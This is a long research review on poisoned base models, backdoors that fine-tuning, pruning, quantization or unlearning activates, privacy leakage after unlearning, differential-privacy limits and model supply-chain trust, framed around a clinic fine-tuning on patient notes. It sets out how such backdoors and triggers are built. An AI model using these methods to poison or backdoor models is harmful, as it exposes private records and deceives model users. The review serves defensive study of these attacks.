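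Two reviews of earlier work don't describe the combination either. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li and colleagues write that earlier attacks either need preparation before the unlearning, such as planting a backdoor, or compare the model's old and new versions. Someone who poisoned the clinic's base model and compared its answers before and after a deletion would do both. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 papers on attacks and unlearning, and treats backdoors and membership inference as separate classes of attack.

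The closest evidence comes from language models that misbehave only after their user modifies them and image classifiers that misbehave only after their owner unlearns certain images.

### Language models that misbehave after the user modifies them

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, planted behaviour that appears once the user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Before release, their attacker trains the model to minimize

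λ₁ · KL(θ, θ_r) + λ₂ · L_bad(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · L_bad(θ + noise).

ft(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run of 50 steps, and L_bad is the loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions are from those of a well-behaved model θ_r, and it keeps the released version looking normal. The attacker doesn't know what data the victim will use, so they run the simulation on a general set of instructions. The noise term helps the behaviour appear after weight changes that differ from the simulated one.

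Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) did the same for pruning in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. Pruning sets a model's least important weights to zero to save memory. They trained the unwanted behaviour into the half of the weights that pruning is least likely to remove. They then trained the model to behave well again, changing only the 1% or 5% of weights that pruning is most likely to remove. When the user prunes the model, the correction disappears and the behaviour returns.

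Quantization saves memory by rounding the weights to a small set of values. If the available values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to misbehave, then trained the misbehaviour away while keeping every weight inside the interval that rounds to the same value as before. The full-precision model behaves well, but rounding it gives the same result as rounding the misbehaving one.

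All three teams tested whether the user's step would make a model answer harmful requests. The table shows the share of these requests the model answered in some of each paper's strongest results.

| What the user does | Model | Poisoned, before | Poisoned, after | Honest, after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on mathematics problems | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 94.7% | 24.2% | Gloaguen and colleagues |
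| Prunes 20% of the weights | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 95.7% | 8.0% | Egashira and colleagues |
| Quantizes to 4 bits | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.5% | 96.2% | 2.7% | Song and colleagues |

The attacks also made models refuse ordinary questions or advertise a fast-food chain, with success rates after pruning of up to 98.7% for refusals and 99.5% for advertising. But the attacks did not always work. With one pruning setting, a poisoned Llama 3.1 answered 19.3% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for an unpoisoned copy.

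An attack's reliability seems to depend on how well the attacker can predict the user's step. Rounding is predictable because it follows fixed public rules. Pruning is nearly as predictable, and in many of the tests it removed more than 99% of the weights that held the correction. Fine-tuning depends on the user's own data and settings, and its results vary far more. When Gloaguen and colleagues fully fine-tuned a poisoned Llama-3.2-1B on medical questions, 43.6% of its replies contained the advertisement. The figure was 8.8% with LoRA, 0.6% with twice the learning rate, and 0.4% with plain gradient descent as the optimizer. The researchers call the attack robust to such choices, but these figures suggest that it works well near the default settings of a popular training library and poorly elsewhere. Many users keep the defaults, so the attack is still a real threat.

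Of the three, fine-tuning is the best guide to what unlearning might do, because both change the weights in a way that depends on records and settings the attacker can't see. But the attacker in these papers chooses the unwanted behaviour before release. The attacker can write an advertisement in advance but doesn't know what is in the clinic's notes. Zhang and colleagues' hidden instruction to repeat training data shows that planted behaviour can disclose text that did not exist at release, but their attack works without any deletion.

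### Backdoors that unlearning activates

A backdoor in an image classifier usually depends on a trigger, such as a faint pattern that the attacker can add to any image. The classifier works normally on ordinary images but assigns the attacker's chosen label to any image with the pattern. An unlearning-activated backdoor stays weak until the model's owner unlearns certain records. To create one, the attacker adds two kinds of altered image to the training data. Some train the model to link the pattern to the chosen label, and others train it to ignore the pattern. When the owner unlearns the second kind, the link remains and the backdoor becomes active.

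In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) call their version UNCLEAN. They added an almost invisible pattern to about 5% of the training images and left every label correct. Because the pattern appeared on images of several classes, the model linked it only weakly to the target class. They then had the model unlearn unaltered images from outside the target class, which weakened the pattern's links to the other classes and left its link to the target class in place.

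On CIFAR-10, the model gave the target label to 28.3% of images with the pattern before unlearning. This rose to between 78.2% and 92.7% afterwards, depending on which of five approximate methods was used. Gradient ascent gave 78.6%. After unlearning with the method that gave the highest figure, the model labelled none of the forget set correctly, so that method erased far more than a deletion of one patient's notes should.

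Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that UNCLEAN activates the backdoor by unlearning images that the attacker never submitted for training. In their own attack, published in July 2026, the attacker may delete only images that the attacker submitted. The attacker trains one neural network to make the trigger and another to make the camouflage, their name for the images that suppress it. To test both, the attacker repeatedly trains a stand-in model, unlearns some of the camouflage from it and measures the result.

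In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the owner unlearned 250 camouflage images, or 0.5% of the training data. The table shows the share of images with the trigger that received the target label before and after the unlearning. It includes Zhao and colleagues' own test of UNCLEAN.

| Unlearning method | New attack | UNCLEAN, retested |
|---|---|---|
| SISA, which retrains the affected part | 8.9% → 89.0% | 14.3% → 83.5% |
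| First-Order, a form of gradient ascent | 12.7% → 87.9% | 22.8% → 41.7% |
| PUMA, which reweights the remaining data | 13.7% → 87.0% | 22.8% → 47.4% |

SISA, a form of exact unlearning, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and retrains only those whose data included a deleted record. It activates the backdoor because it works as intended. Deletion removes the camouflage but leaves the trigger images in the data, so the retrained model learns from them without interference. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 91.4% to 90.8%, so general damage to the model can't explain the change. With gradient ascent, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 83.2%, but Zhao and colleagues report that unlearning the same number of ordinary images did comparable damage.

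The camouflage is essential to the attack. When Zhao and colleagues left out the network that makes it, the model already gave 61.7% of triggered images the target label before any deletion, and unlearning raised this only to 69.4%.

Camouflage can be much easier to make than this. Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *ReVeil*, add random noise to images that carry the trigger and give them their correct labels, which requires no access to the victim's model or a stand-in for it. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the success rate of one common trigger from 100% to 17.7%. They report that unlearning the noisy images restores a high success rate.

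*Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brings such backdoors to language models, but its attacker is the party that does the unlearning. In its scenario, a company publishes a model and says it has removed certain content. The model no longer answers questions about that content unless the prompt begins with a trigger such as "current year: 2025". To create this backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the forget set and trains the model to keep answering those examples correctly. Triggers worked better at the start of the prompt than in the middle or at the end, because language models give the first few tokens a great deal of attention regardless of their content. The attack discloses text that the company claimed to delete, not the retained records, and it fails if the party doing the unlearning is honest, as the clinic is.

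### What separates these attacks from the clinic

The image attacks work because the attacker controls training data. Both the trigger images and the camouflage are among the records, so a deletion can remove the camouflage and leave the trigger images. The clinic's attacker supplies only the starting weights. Nothing was planted in the patient notes to suppress a leak, so a patient's deletion request has no camouflage to remove. None of these experiments gives a reason to expect that ordinary notes would happen to suppress the leak.

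The attackers also choose what to delete, and usually when. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the attacker asks to delete 250 images made for that purpose. At the clinic, the request comes from a patient who doesn't know about the attacker and wants her own 40 notes deleted.

The harm in the backdoor papers also differs from a privacy leak, because misclassifying a truck as an airplane reveals nothing about the training images. Showing a leak would require measuring membership inference or data extraction on the records that remain after unlearning, and none of these papers reports doing so.

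*SoK* (2026) describes a case where altering data and then unlearning it can increase a privacy leak. The data are images that their owners have altered so that models can't learn much from them. When a model unlearns these images, membership inference on the clean versions can succeed more often than it does against a retrained model. The paper concludes that the deletion may make the clean images easier to identify. Membership inference on them can improve even when the model's accuracy suggests that it has forgotten them. But here the alterations are in the training data, not the base model, and the owner makes them for protection. The images at risk are also versions of the deleted ones, unlike the data of the clinic's other patients.

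### Why the pieces might combine

No experiment directly tests whether a user's unlearning could worsen a poisoned model's leak. The argument that it could is an inference from findings on unpoisoned models, where Fu et al. and Xue et al. found that retained records can become easier to identify after unlearning. If poisoning makes a model memorize more and unlearning exposes more of what it memorized, the two effects might reinforce each other.

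Gradient ascent offers one possible mechanism. Combined with further training on the retained records R, ascent on the forget set F amounts to minimizing

L(θ; R) − α L(θ; F),

where α sets the strength of the forgetting. This has the same form as the objective in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, with the deleted notes in place of the decoys, so ascent on a deleted note that closely resembles a retained one could make the retained one stand out. Two sisters who attend the clinic might have notes with the same address, family history and wording. If one sister asks for deletion, the clinic's ascent on her notes would raise the loss close to the other sister's notes, while further training kept the loss on those notes low.

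The further training may matter more than the gradient ascent. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024) found that several approximate unlearning methods increased leakage for a significant fraction of the retained records. The worst was NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the rest. It made membership inference work better on nearly 70% of the retained records, though random variation alone would improve the attack on about half of them. The paper's explanation, which is plausible, is that these methods train on the retained records again and so give the model another chance to overfit to them.

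If Rashid and colleagues' poison still affects the fine-tuned model, extra passes over the retained notes would increase the leak more than they would in an unpoisoned model. In trying to delete notes, the clinic would be repeating the step that the attacker prepared for. This could happen even if the deleted notes don't resemble anyone else's.

### Why they might not

The attacker has to prepare the weights without knowing which records the clinic will delete or how. The advertisement that Gloaguen and colleagues planted nearly vanished when the user doubled the learning rate, and a clinic has many more choices to make when it unlearns, since it could use gradient ascent, another approximate method or retraining, each with its own settings. Zhao and colleagues found that their attack still mostly worked when the victim used a different unlearning method from the one the attacker had simulated.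 But their attacker always chose the images to delete, so the test shows only that an attack can succeed when the attacker doesn't know the method.

The clinic's fine-tuning may also weaken the poison. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, the advertisement appeared in 26.1% of replies after 2,000 steps of training on mathematics and in 8.2% after 10,000 steps. On medical questions it fell less, from 43.6% to 31.1%. Wen and colleagues' attack survived long fine-tuning, so some poison lasts. But whether a later deletion can set off the leak depends on whether any of the poison has yet to take effect after fine-tuning. It may all have taken effect by then, in which case the notes are already easier to extract and there is nothing left for a deletion to set off.

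Retraining avoids this wear because it starts again from the poisoned weights. But the clinic repeats its original fine-tuning with only 40 fewer notes, so the leak should be about the same size as before, apart from the few records that the privacy onion effect exposes.

There is also a limit to how much a deletion can sharpen a secret. In the earlier invented example, ordinary training gave Maria's true file number a probability of 0.10 and each of nine alternatives 0.082. If a deletion wiped out one alternative and all its probability went to the true number, that number would rise only to about 0.18. After successful poisoning, each alternative has a probability of just 0.0025, so wiping one out would add at most that much. For short secrets like this, poisoning and deletion both take probability from the same alternatives, so the combined leak could be smaller than the sum of the two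 separate effects.

Finally, unlearning some items can make a model forget others, as *PrivUn* found for related personal data. Li and colleagues measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scoring from 0 to 1 how correctly each model answered questions about a person, a product or a medical term. They had the models unlearn items whose internal representations overlapped with those of chosen targets, even when the items and targets had no obvious connection. The score for the targets fell by 0.331 on average, although no unlearning request had named them. When the models unlearned the same number of random items, the targets' score fell by 0.052.

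The same effect could make other patients' notes harder to extract. But Li and colleagues tested general facts, not private training records, and a model that answers questions badly may still complete a memorized sentence. Their evidence therefore weakens the case for a leak but doesn't rule one out.

A sudden jump in leakage like the one in the image classifiers seems unlikely when the attacker controls neither the notes nor the deletion request. A modest rise for some retained records is more plausible, especially with methods that train on those records again. An attacker would have little reason to depend on this rise, since the poisoned model already leaks without any deletion, but it could harm patients even if the attacker didn't plan it.

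### A test that would settle it

An experiment could answer the question by measuring the same leak with a clean and a poisoned base model, before and after unlearning. The researchers would fine-tune both models on the same notes, with the same settings, and delete the same patients' notes from both. They would choose 500 retained notes in advance and count how many an attacker can extract. They would also finalize the poisoned weights before choosing which notes to delete, because a real attacker couldn't foresee that choice.

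The numbers below are invented, although the counts before unlearning match what Rashid and colleagues measured for personal records with Llama-2. The last column is a control in which the researchers fine-tune each base model again without the deleted notes.

| Base model | Before unlearning | After approximate unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Poisoned | 32 | 50 | 34 |

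Comparing 10 with 50 would be misleading, because the poisoned model leaked more from the start. Comparing 32 with 50 isn't enough either, since unlearning also increased the leak from the clean model. The combination accounts for what remains after subtracting the ordinary effect of unlearning:

(50 − 32) − (10 − 8) = 16.

Of the 50 extractions, 16 are due to the combination of poisoning and unlearning. Of the others, 8 would have happened with a clean model and no unlearning, the poison alone adds 24, and unlearning alone adds 2.

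The retraining control shows whether the missing notes or the unlearning method caused the extra leak. The same subtraction gives (34 − 32) − (9 − 8) = 1, so nearly all of the 16 extra notes leaked because of the approximate method, and the clinic could avoid leaking them by retraining. If the poisoned model had instead leaked 49 notes after retraining, the result would be 16 again. That would mean the missing notes caused the extra leak, and even exact unlearning would set it off.

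The figure of 16 comes from adding the separate effects, but they might multiply instead. Unlearning raised the clean model's leak by a quarter, and the same proportional rise would take the poisoned model from 32 to 40, leaving only 10 extractions unexplained. Researchers should choose one comparison before they see the results, or report both.

The team would have to repeat the whole experiment several times, because chance could easily produce much of the estimate of 16 in a single run. If the four counts were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 10. Testing the same notes each time should reduce this error, but the order of the training examples and other random choices add variation.

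Another control would train both fine-tuned models further on the retained notes, for as long as the unlearning method does, but without gradient ascent. If the poisoned model still leaked 50 notes, the extra training would be the cause, and any routine update to the clinic's model could cause the same leak. The team should also try different kinds of deletions, such as random patients and close relatives of the people whose notes they test. Reporting the change for each note would show whether a few patients become much more exposed even if the total stays the same.

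The basic count should give the attacker access only to the updated model. A second count could let the attacker compare the old and updated models, which helps even when the base model isn't poisoned. Repeating the second count with the clean model would measure how much the comparison helps without poisoning.

None of this needs new methods. Rashid and colleagues have already carried out the poisoning and extraction on a model with 7 billion weights. Each repetition requires two fine-tuning runs, two unlearning runs and two retraining runs, plus the extra-training control.

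## What deletion and privacy guarantees promise when the starting model is poisoned

Definitions of unlearning usually don't specify the starting weights. For example, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) requires the updated model to behave as if it had been trained only on the retained records. This omission matters to a clinic that fine-tunes a downloaded model, because that model could already be poisoned.

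Let T(θ_b, D) stand for the model that results from fine-tuning a base model with weights θ_b on data D. The clinic's data consist of the forget set F and the retained records R. With the starting weights written in, the requirement is

Unlearn(T(θ_b, D), F) ≈ T(θ_b, R),

where ≈ stands for an exact or approximate match between the two distributions. If an attacker altered the download, the clinic starts from poisoned weights θ_p, and the requirement becomes

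Unlearn(T(θ_p, D), F) ≈ T(θ_p, R).

A deletion guarantee can require the unlearned model to match one retrained from the same poisoned starting model without the deleted records. Both models are then affected by the poison and trained on the retained records. The unlearned model can therefore meet the guarantee perfectly and still leak the retained records as badly as it did before the deletion.

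### Exact unlearning at the clinic

Suppose the clinic's base model leaks as much as the poisoned Llama-2 that Rashid and colleagues tested on personal records, where the attacker completed 32 of 500 records, compared with 8 without poisoning. One patient asks the clinic to delete her 40 notes, and the clinic retrains from the downloaded weights without them. This is exact unlearning, because the clinic's deletion procedure is the same as the retraining procedure it is required to match.

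The clinic has kept its promise to her, because her notes do not influence the new model. But an attacker could still complete about 32 of 500 similar retained notes. The attacker could not have completed 24 of those if the base model had not been poisoned, and the definition does not count their exposure as a failure.

A stricter definition could put an unpoisoned base model's weights on the right-hand side. To meet it, the clinic would need to know those weights, and if it did, it could train from them instead.

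Suppose one of Feng and Tramèr's data traps captured one of the deleted notes during the original training. Exact unlearning retrains without that note, which resets the trap to its starting state. The trap can then capture the next note that activates it. Exact unlearning would remove one patient's text from the weights and might write another patient's in its place. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from how the trap works.

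### What certificates and audits check

Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that the result is within a stated ε and δ of retraining. The proof covers every set of possible models, including the set of models from which an attacker can extract a particular retained note. The certificate therefore also limits leaks of retained records relative to retraining. The probability of such a leak after unlearning is at most e^ε times the probability after retraining, plus δ.

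Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible. If each retained note has a 1.6% chance of extraction after retraining from a clean base model (8 in 500), the certificate limits the chance after unlearning to about 1.8%. If the chance is 6.4% after retraining from a poisoned model (32 in 500), the limit is about 7.1%. The certificate would therefore rule out a large extra leak from the unlearning method, but its baseline already includes the leak caused by the poison. It also covers only the updated model, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who kept answers from the old one.

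An audit measures a particular model instead of proving something about a method. Tiwary and colleagues want a provider to be able to show a user that it carried out a deletion. Their audit score for a text of T tokens is

G = (1/T) Σ [log p_before(x_t) − log p_after(x_t)],

which is the rise in the average loss per token. If unlearning raises the loss on a deleted note from 1.2 to 4.0, its score is 2.8. A retained note that goes from 1.2 to 1.3 scores 0.1. The audit succeeds if the scores separate deleted records from retained ones, which the team measures with the AUC.

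The paper uses "base model" to mean the model before unlearning, which has already been trained on the user's data. The audit never examines the downloaded pretrained model. Both models in the comparison were built from it, so any effect of the poison that is the same in both cancels out in the subtraction.

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods, mainly on questions about invented authors. No method did well on all four measures: forgetting, performance on retained data, resistance to leakage and auditability. Their leakage measure tests whether an outsider can distinguish the model's answers about deleted records from its answers about other data, not whether the outsider can extract a retained record.

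They then add two steps to make any method pass. The first, GapWiden, trains the model until each deleted record's score reaches about 6, which makes its tokens roughly 400 times less probable on average. It also penalizes any change in the probabilities of retained records. If the poison had made a retained note easy to extract, this penalty would help keep it extractable, and the result would count as a success in the audit.

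The second step, GapVeil, is more troubling for someone who requests deletion. It generates answers with the model from before unlearning and rejects any draft whose audit score is too high. The clinic would keep running the weights that had memorized the patient's notes and would only filter their output. The team reports that all eleven methods then match a retrained model on auditability and leakage. But anyone who obtained the weights or got past the filter could still try to extract her notes.

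### Why differential privacy works from any starting weights

Differential privacy also compares two training runs that start from the same weights, but one record is missing from the second run. Let D⁻ be the clinic's data without one note. Training is differentially private if, for every such note and every set S of possible models,

Pr[T(θ_b, D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(θ_b, D⁻) in S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two runs exchanged. The inequality has the same form as the one for approximate unlearning. The difference is that the note at risk is on one side only. If poison makes the model reveal that note, the two sides move apart, and the inequality limits how far they can go.

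The usual way to achieve this is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step, the clinic

1. computes a separate gradient for each note in the batch,
2. shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C,
3. adds the gradients together, with random noise in proportion to C, and
4. uses the result to update the weights.

Suppose C is 1. An ordinary note has a gradient of length 0.8, but the attacker has prepared the weights so that Maria's note has one of length 40. The clinic shortens her gradient to length 1 before adding it to the sum, so her note changes the sum by at most 1. The attacker can still choose the direction of that change. The noise is the same size whatever the weights are.

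The proof relies only on this fact, which is true at every step, whatever the weights are. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) therefore states that an adversary can set the initial weights without affecting the guarantee. The guarantee also holds with LoRA, because the frozen weights can't store any information about the notes.

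### How much an attacker can learn at a given epsilon

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker's test labels Maria's note a member. If her note was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). So

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The table assumes that δ is negligible.

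| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05% | 0.105% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

In the earlier example, the clinic used 100 of the 10,000 candidate notes. With an epsilon of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker would on average flag 99 notes the clinic didn't use and fewer than three that it did. Those flags would be nearly worthless, however the attacker prepared the base model.

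At an epsilon of 10, the formula gives a limit far above 100%, so an attack could identify essentially every member without exceeding it. Some protection remains at extremely low false-positive rates. If the attacker can tolerate only one false positive in a million, the true-positive rate can be at most about 2.2%.

The same reasoning applies to extraction. If an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing Maria's four-digit file number without her note in the data, training on the note at an epsilon of 1 can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 10,000.

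### How close a poisoned model comes to the limit

Many users of differential privacy accept a large epsilon because ordinary attacks extract far less information than the guarantee allows. Poisoned starting weights remove much of this safety margin.

Feng and Tramèr built a pretrained model that behaves like the worst case in the privacy proof for DP-SGD, where one weight receives a full-length gradient if a certain record is present and none if it is absent. Real models rarely behave like this, so the proof's limit on leakage had seemed pessimistic. One unit in their model responds strongly to a chosen record and to nothing else, so at every step the record's clipped gradient falls almost entirely on the weights attached to that unit. The attacker then queries the fine-tuned model on the record and looks for a change in the output.

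The measured leakage came close to the proven limit without exceeding it. They conclude that a loose guarantee is unsafe when the user doesn't trust the model's provider, and they cite a production system with an epsilon above 8. Their test used an image classifier with most of its weights frozen, which makes the backdoor easier to build, so the result is not direct evidence about language models.

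Annamalai and De Cristofaro found a similar effect without designing a special unit. They trained small image classifiers 200 times, half with a chosen record and half without it. They then used the attacker's error rates to calculate a measured epsilon, the smallest value consistent with the leakage at 95% confidence. The stated epsilon was 10 throughout.

| Data | Measured epsilon, ordinary starting weights | Measured epsilon, weights chosen to help the attacker |
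|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

On CIFAR-10, an epsilon of 0.69 corresponds to a true-positive rate about twice the false-positive rate, and an epsilon of 4.96 to one about 143 times as high. With only 1,000 training records, the measured epsilon rose to 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10.

The auditors made the helpful starting weights by first training on similar images. The model then had little left to learn from ordinary records, so their gradients became small and the chosen record stood out. Liu and colleagues similarly prepare a base model on text from the victim's domain. The audit also suggests that an unpoisoned base model with a lot of medical training could reduce the clinic's safety margin. But the audit used a record chosen to be as exposed as possible, so a typical patient would be at less risk.

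### What happened to the attacks under differential privacy

Four of the poisoning papers also tested their attacks against differentially private training. The table compares each poisoned model with and without a finite epsilon.

| Attack | Epsilon | Leak, without → with privacy | Cost to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues | 10 | 19 → 4 records reconstructed | Perplexity 65 → 100 |
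| Zhang and colleagues | 4 to 100 | 50.9% → 0.9–1.3% of each reply matches a real query | Maths accuracy 14.0% → 1.2–4.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.05 to 2 | Membership AUC 99.8% → 53.5–55.1% | Perplexity 23 → 25–28 |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | 10 | Secret ranked first → below the average wrong candidate | Loss 0.71 → 4.81 |

Rashid and colleagues report that poisoning still raised the membership AUC at an epsilon of 10, from 50.6% with the plain loss test on the honest model to 61.2% with the reference-model test on the poisoned one. This comparison changes both the model and the test. In the same paper's main experiments, changing only the test from the loss test to the reference-model test raised the AUC on personal data from 76.6% to 90.6% for an honest GPT-Neo. The extraction result is a fairer comparison, with 4 records extracted from the poisoned model and none from the honest one.

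Raising epsilon from 10 to 50 hardly changed the results. The attacker reconstructed 5 records, and perplexity stayed near 97. Rashid and colleagues describe a model with this loss of quality as almost unusable. Since adding less noise restored so little quality, something else, such as gradient clipping or the training settings, may have caused much of the loss.

The drawbacks of differential privacy were even greater when Zhang and colleagues tested it against their hidden instruction to repeat training queries. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, differentially private training cut the leak to almost nothing at every epsilon they tried, but the model lost at least two-thirds of its accuracy on mathematics. Training also took about 1.5 times as much memory and time. The attack failed even at an epsilon of 100, which gives no meaningful guarantee, so it failed for practical reasons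 and not because the guarantee ruled it out. Users can't rely on other attacks failing this way, since Feng and Tramèr's design comes much closer to the theoretical limit on leakage.

These drawbacks may not be typical. Annamalai and De Cristofaro note that careful tuning and public pretraining have narrowed the gap between private and ordinary training. But neither paper gives a clinic much reason to expect private training to work well on the first attempt.

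Liu and colleagues' results point to a different problem, which is that privacy noise widens the lead in quality that already made such a poisoned model attractive. The noise makes it hard to learn a new domain. At an epsilon of 0.05, the unpoisoned base model ended with a perplexity of 73.6 and the poisoned one with 27.6.

### Whether any attack got around the limit

Liu and colleagues report one figure that seems to exceed the limit. At an epsilon of 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 10%, the true-positive rate should be at most about 10.5%, but the test on their poisoned model reached 12.89%.

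The percentages in that table are consistent with a test of 349 records, in which 12.89% is 45 records and the limit is about 37. Chance could easily produce a difference of eight. The honest model also exceeded its limit in the same test, where the attacker identified 8 of its records at a 1% false-positive rate and the limit was about 4. The formula restricts the average over many training runs, so a small excess in one run is not a violation.

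Their poisoned model exposed three email addresses at the same epsilon, but two features of the experiment fall outside what the guarantee for a single record covers.

One is repetition. The secrets in this test appeared up to about 80 times in the training data, while an epsilon of 0.05 applies to a single record. To find the limit for a secret that appears in k records, remove them one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. The factor e^ε then multiplies k times:

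Pr[T(θ_b, D) in S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[T(θ_b, D without all k records) in S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

With 80 copies, the effective epsilon is 80 × 0.05 = 4, which allows a leak to become about 55 times as likely, plus the δ term.

The other is outside information, since the attacker had a copy of the victim's emails with the addresses masked. Names and other clues in the surrounding text may already make an address easier to guess, and differential privacy limits only what the private fine-tuning adds. Testing the poisoned model before the fine-tuning would show how much the attacker could have guessed anyway. The exposure score estimates how highly the model ranks the true address among all possible ones, so a high score does not mean the model wrote the address out. The poison seems to have mattered, because only the poisoned model exposed the addresses, but the result is compatible with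 the guarantee.

Al Mamun and colleagues make the strongest claim. They say that their loss-probing attack recovers a secret despite DP-SGD, even though the model never outputs it. The attacker lists candidate secrets, measures the loss on each candidate and on slight variations of it, and calculates

sensitivity = (average loss on variations − loss on candidate) / loss on candidate.

The true secret should have a much lower loss than its neighbours, which gives it a high score. In the earlier invented example, Maria's file number scores (6.0 − 0.2)/0.2 = 29 after poisoning, compared with about 0.09 after ordinary training. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that noise shifts the losses of the secret and its neighbours together, so the difference between them remains.

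They tested this on one secret with GPT-2 Small, poisoning the training run itself rather than a released base model.

| Noise setting | Epsilon | Validation loss | Secret's score, in standard deviations from the average wrong candidate | Secret's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
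| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

The secret ranked first only where the paper lists epsilon as infinite, meaning that training had no differential privacy guarantee to evade. At an epsilon of 10, the secret scored below the average wrong candidate, so an attacker would have had no reason to choose it.

The theoretical part of their claim, that differential privacy limits a record's influence on the weights but not on the shape of the loss around that record, is also wrong, because the weights completely determine that shape. S can be the set of all models in which the loss-probing test ranks Maria's number first, and the inequality applies to that set like any other. Their experiment does support the more modest claim that, in this setup, the noise levels that kept the model useful gave no formal protection.

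### What the limit leaves open

The rule for repeated secrets also applies to people with several records. If the clinic trains with an epsilon of 1 per note, the patient with 40 notes has an epsilon of 40, which gives no useful limit. To give her an epsilon of 1, the clinic could either use an epsilon of 0.025 per note or treat all of a patient's notes as one record and clip their combined gradient.

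A guarantee this strong would also cover deletion. If removing all 40 notes from the training data changes the model's distribution by an epsilon of at most 1, the original model would already meet the definition of approximate unlearning at that epsilon, before the patient asked for deletion. Relatives are harder to protect, because if two sisters' notes describe the same inherited disease, the model can still learn the family history from one sister's notes when the other's are left out.

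Each retraining after a deletion weakens the privacy guarantee for the patients who stay. Suppose the clinic retrains with an epsilon of 1 per patient each time, and an attacker keeps access to every version. Each run uses a retained patient's notes with independent noise, so the factors multiply and the epsilons add. After one deletion her total is 2, which allows a true-positive rate of about 7.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. After ten deletions it is 11, which is too high to usefully limit the attacker. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows. The total for the patient who left stops growing, since later runs don't use her notes.

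Approximate unlearning can void the privacy guarantee. The clinic can change a private model in any way without weakening the guarantee, such as by storing the weights at lower precision, as long as it doesn't use the notes again. But gradient ascent uses the deleted notes, and the further training that often accompanies it uses the retained ones. If the clinic runs these steps without clipping the gradients and adding noise, the old epsilon no longer applies to the updated model. The further training also seemed the step most likely to worsen a poisoned model's leak. The clinic would have to make that training private too and add its epsilon to the total.

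All of this assumes the software does what the clinic thinks it does. Annamalai and De Cristofaro cite bugs that broke the guarantee in several DP-SGD programs. An audit can expose such a bug if the measured epsilon clearly exceeds the stated one, although a low measurement doesn't prove the program is correct. Their method needs 200 training runs, which would be expensive for a large language model. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a way to check a program with far fewer runs if the auditor can see inside the training process.

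Malicious code is worse than a bug because it can be hidden. Feng and Tramèr point to earlier work in which tampered training code made a model leak its training data. The code that Li and colleagues hid in a downloaded model could switch off the privacy protection. The inequality holds for any weights an attacker chooses, but only if the clinic's own training procedure runs unaltered.

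## What a user has to trust in a downloaded model

Before the clinic trains a downloaded model on patient notes, it has to trust four things: that it knows who published the file, that nobody has altered the file since, that any code in it is safe to run, and that the weights are harmless. Good checks exist for the first three, but a poisoned base model can pass them all because the attacker can publish it openly, leave it unchanged and include no code.

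### Who published the file, and whether it is unaltered

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight changes the string. If the clinic's download has the same hash as the original developer's release, the clinic has the same file. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that this check depends on where the expected hash comes from. An attacker who uploads a poisoned model can post its hash next to it, and the clinic's download will match that hash. The clinic therefore has to get the hash from the developer, not from whoever offers the download.

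A digital signature helps users detect impostors by identifying a model's publisher. The publisher signs the hashes of the released files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In 2023, as a demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to state a false fact and uploaded it under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. If EleutherAI had signed its models, the copy would have lacked a valid signature from EleutherAI. But a signature does not show that the weights are benign, because an attacker can sign a poisoned model with their own key.

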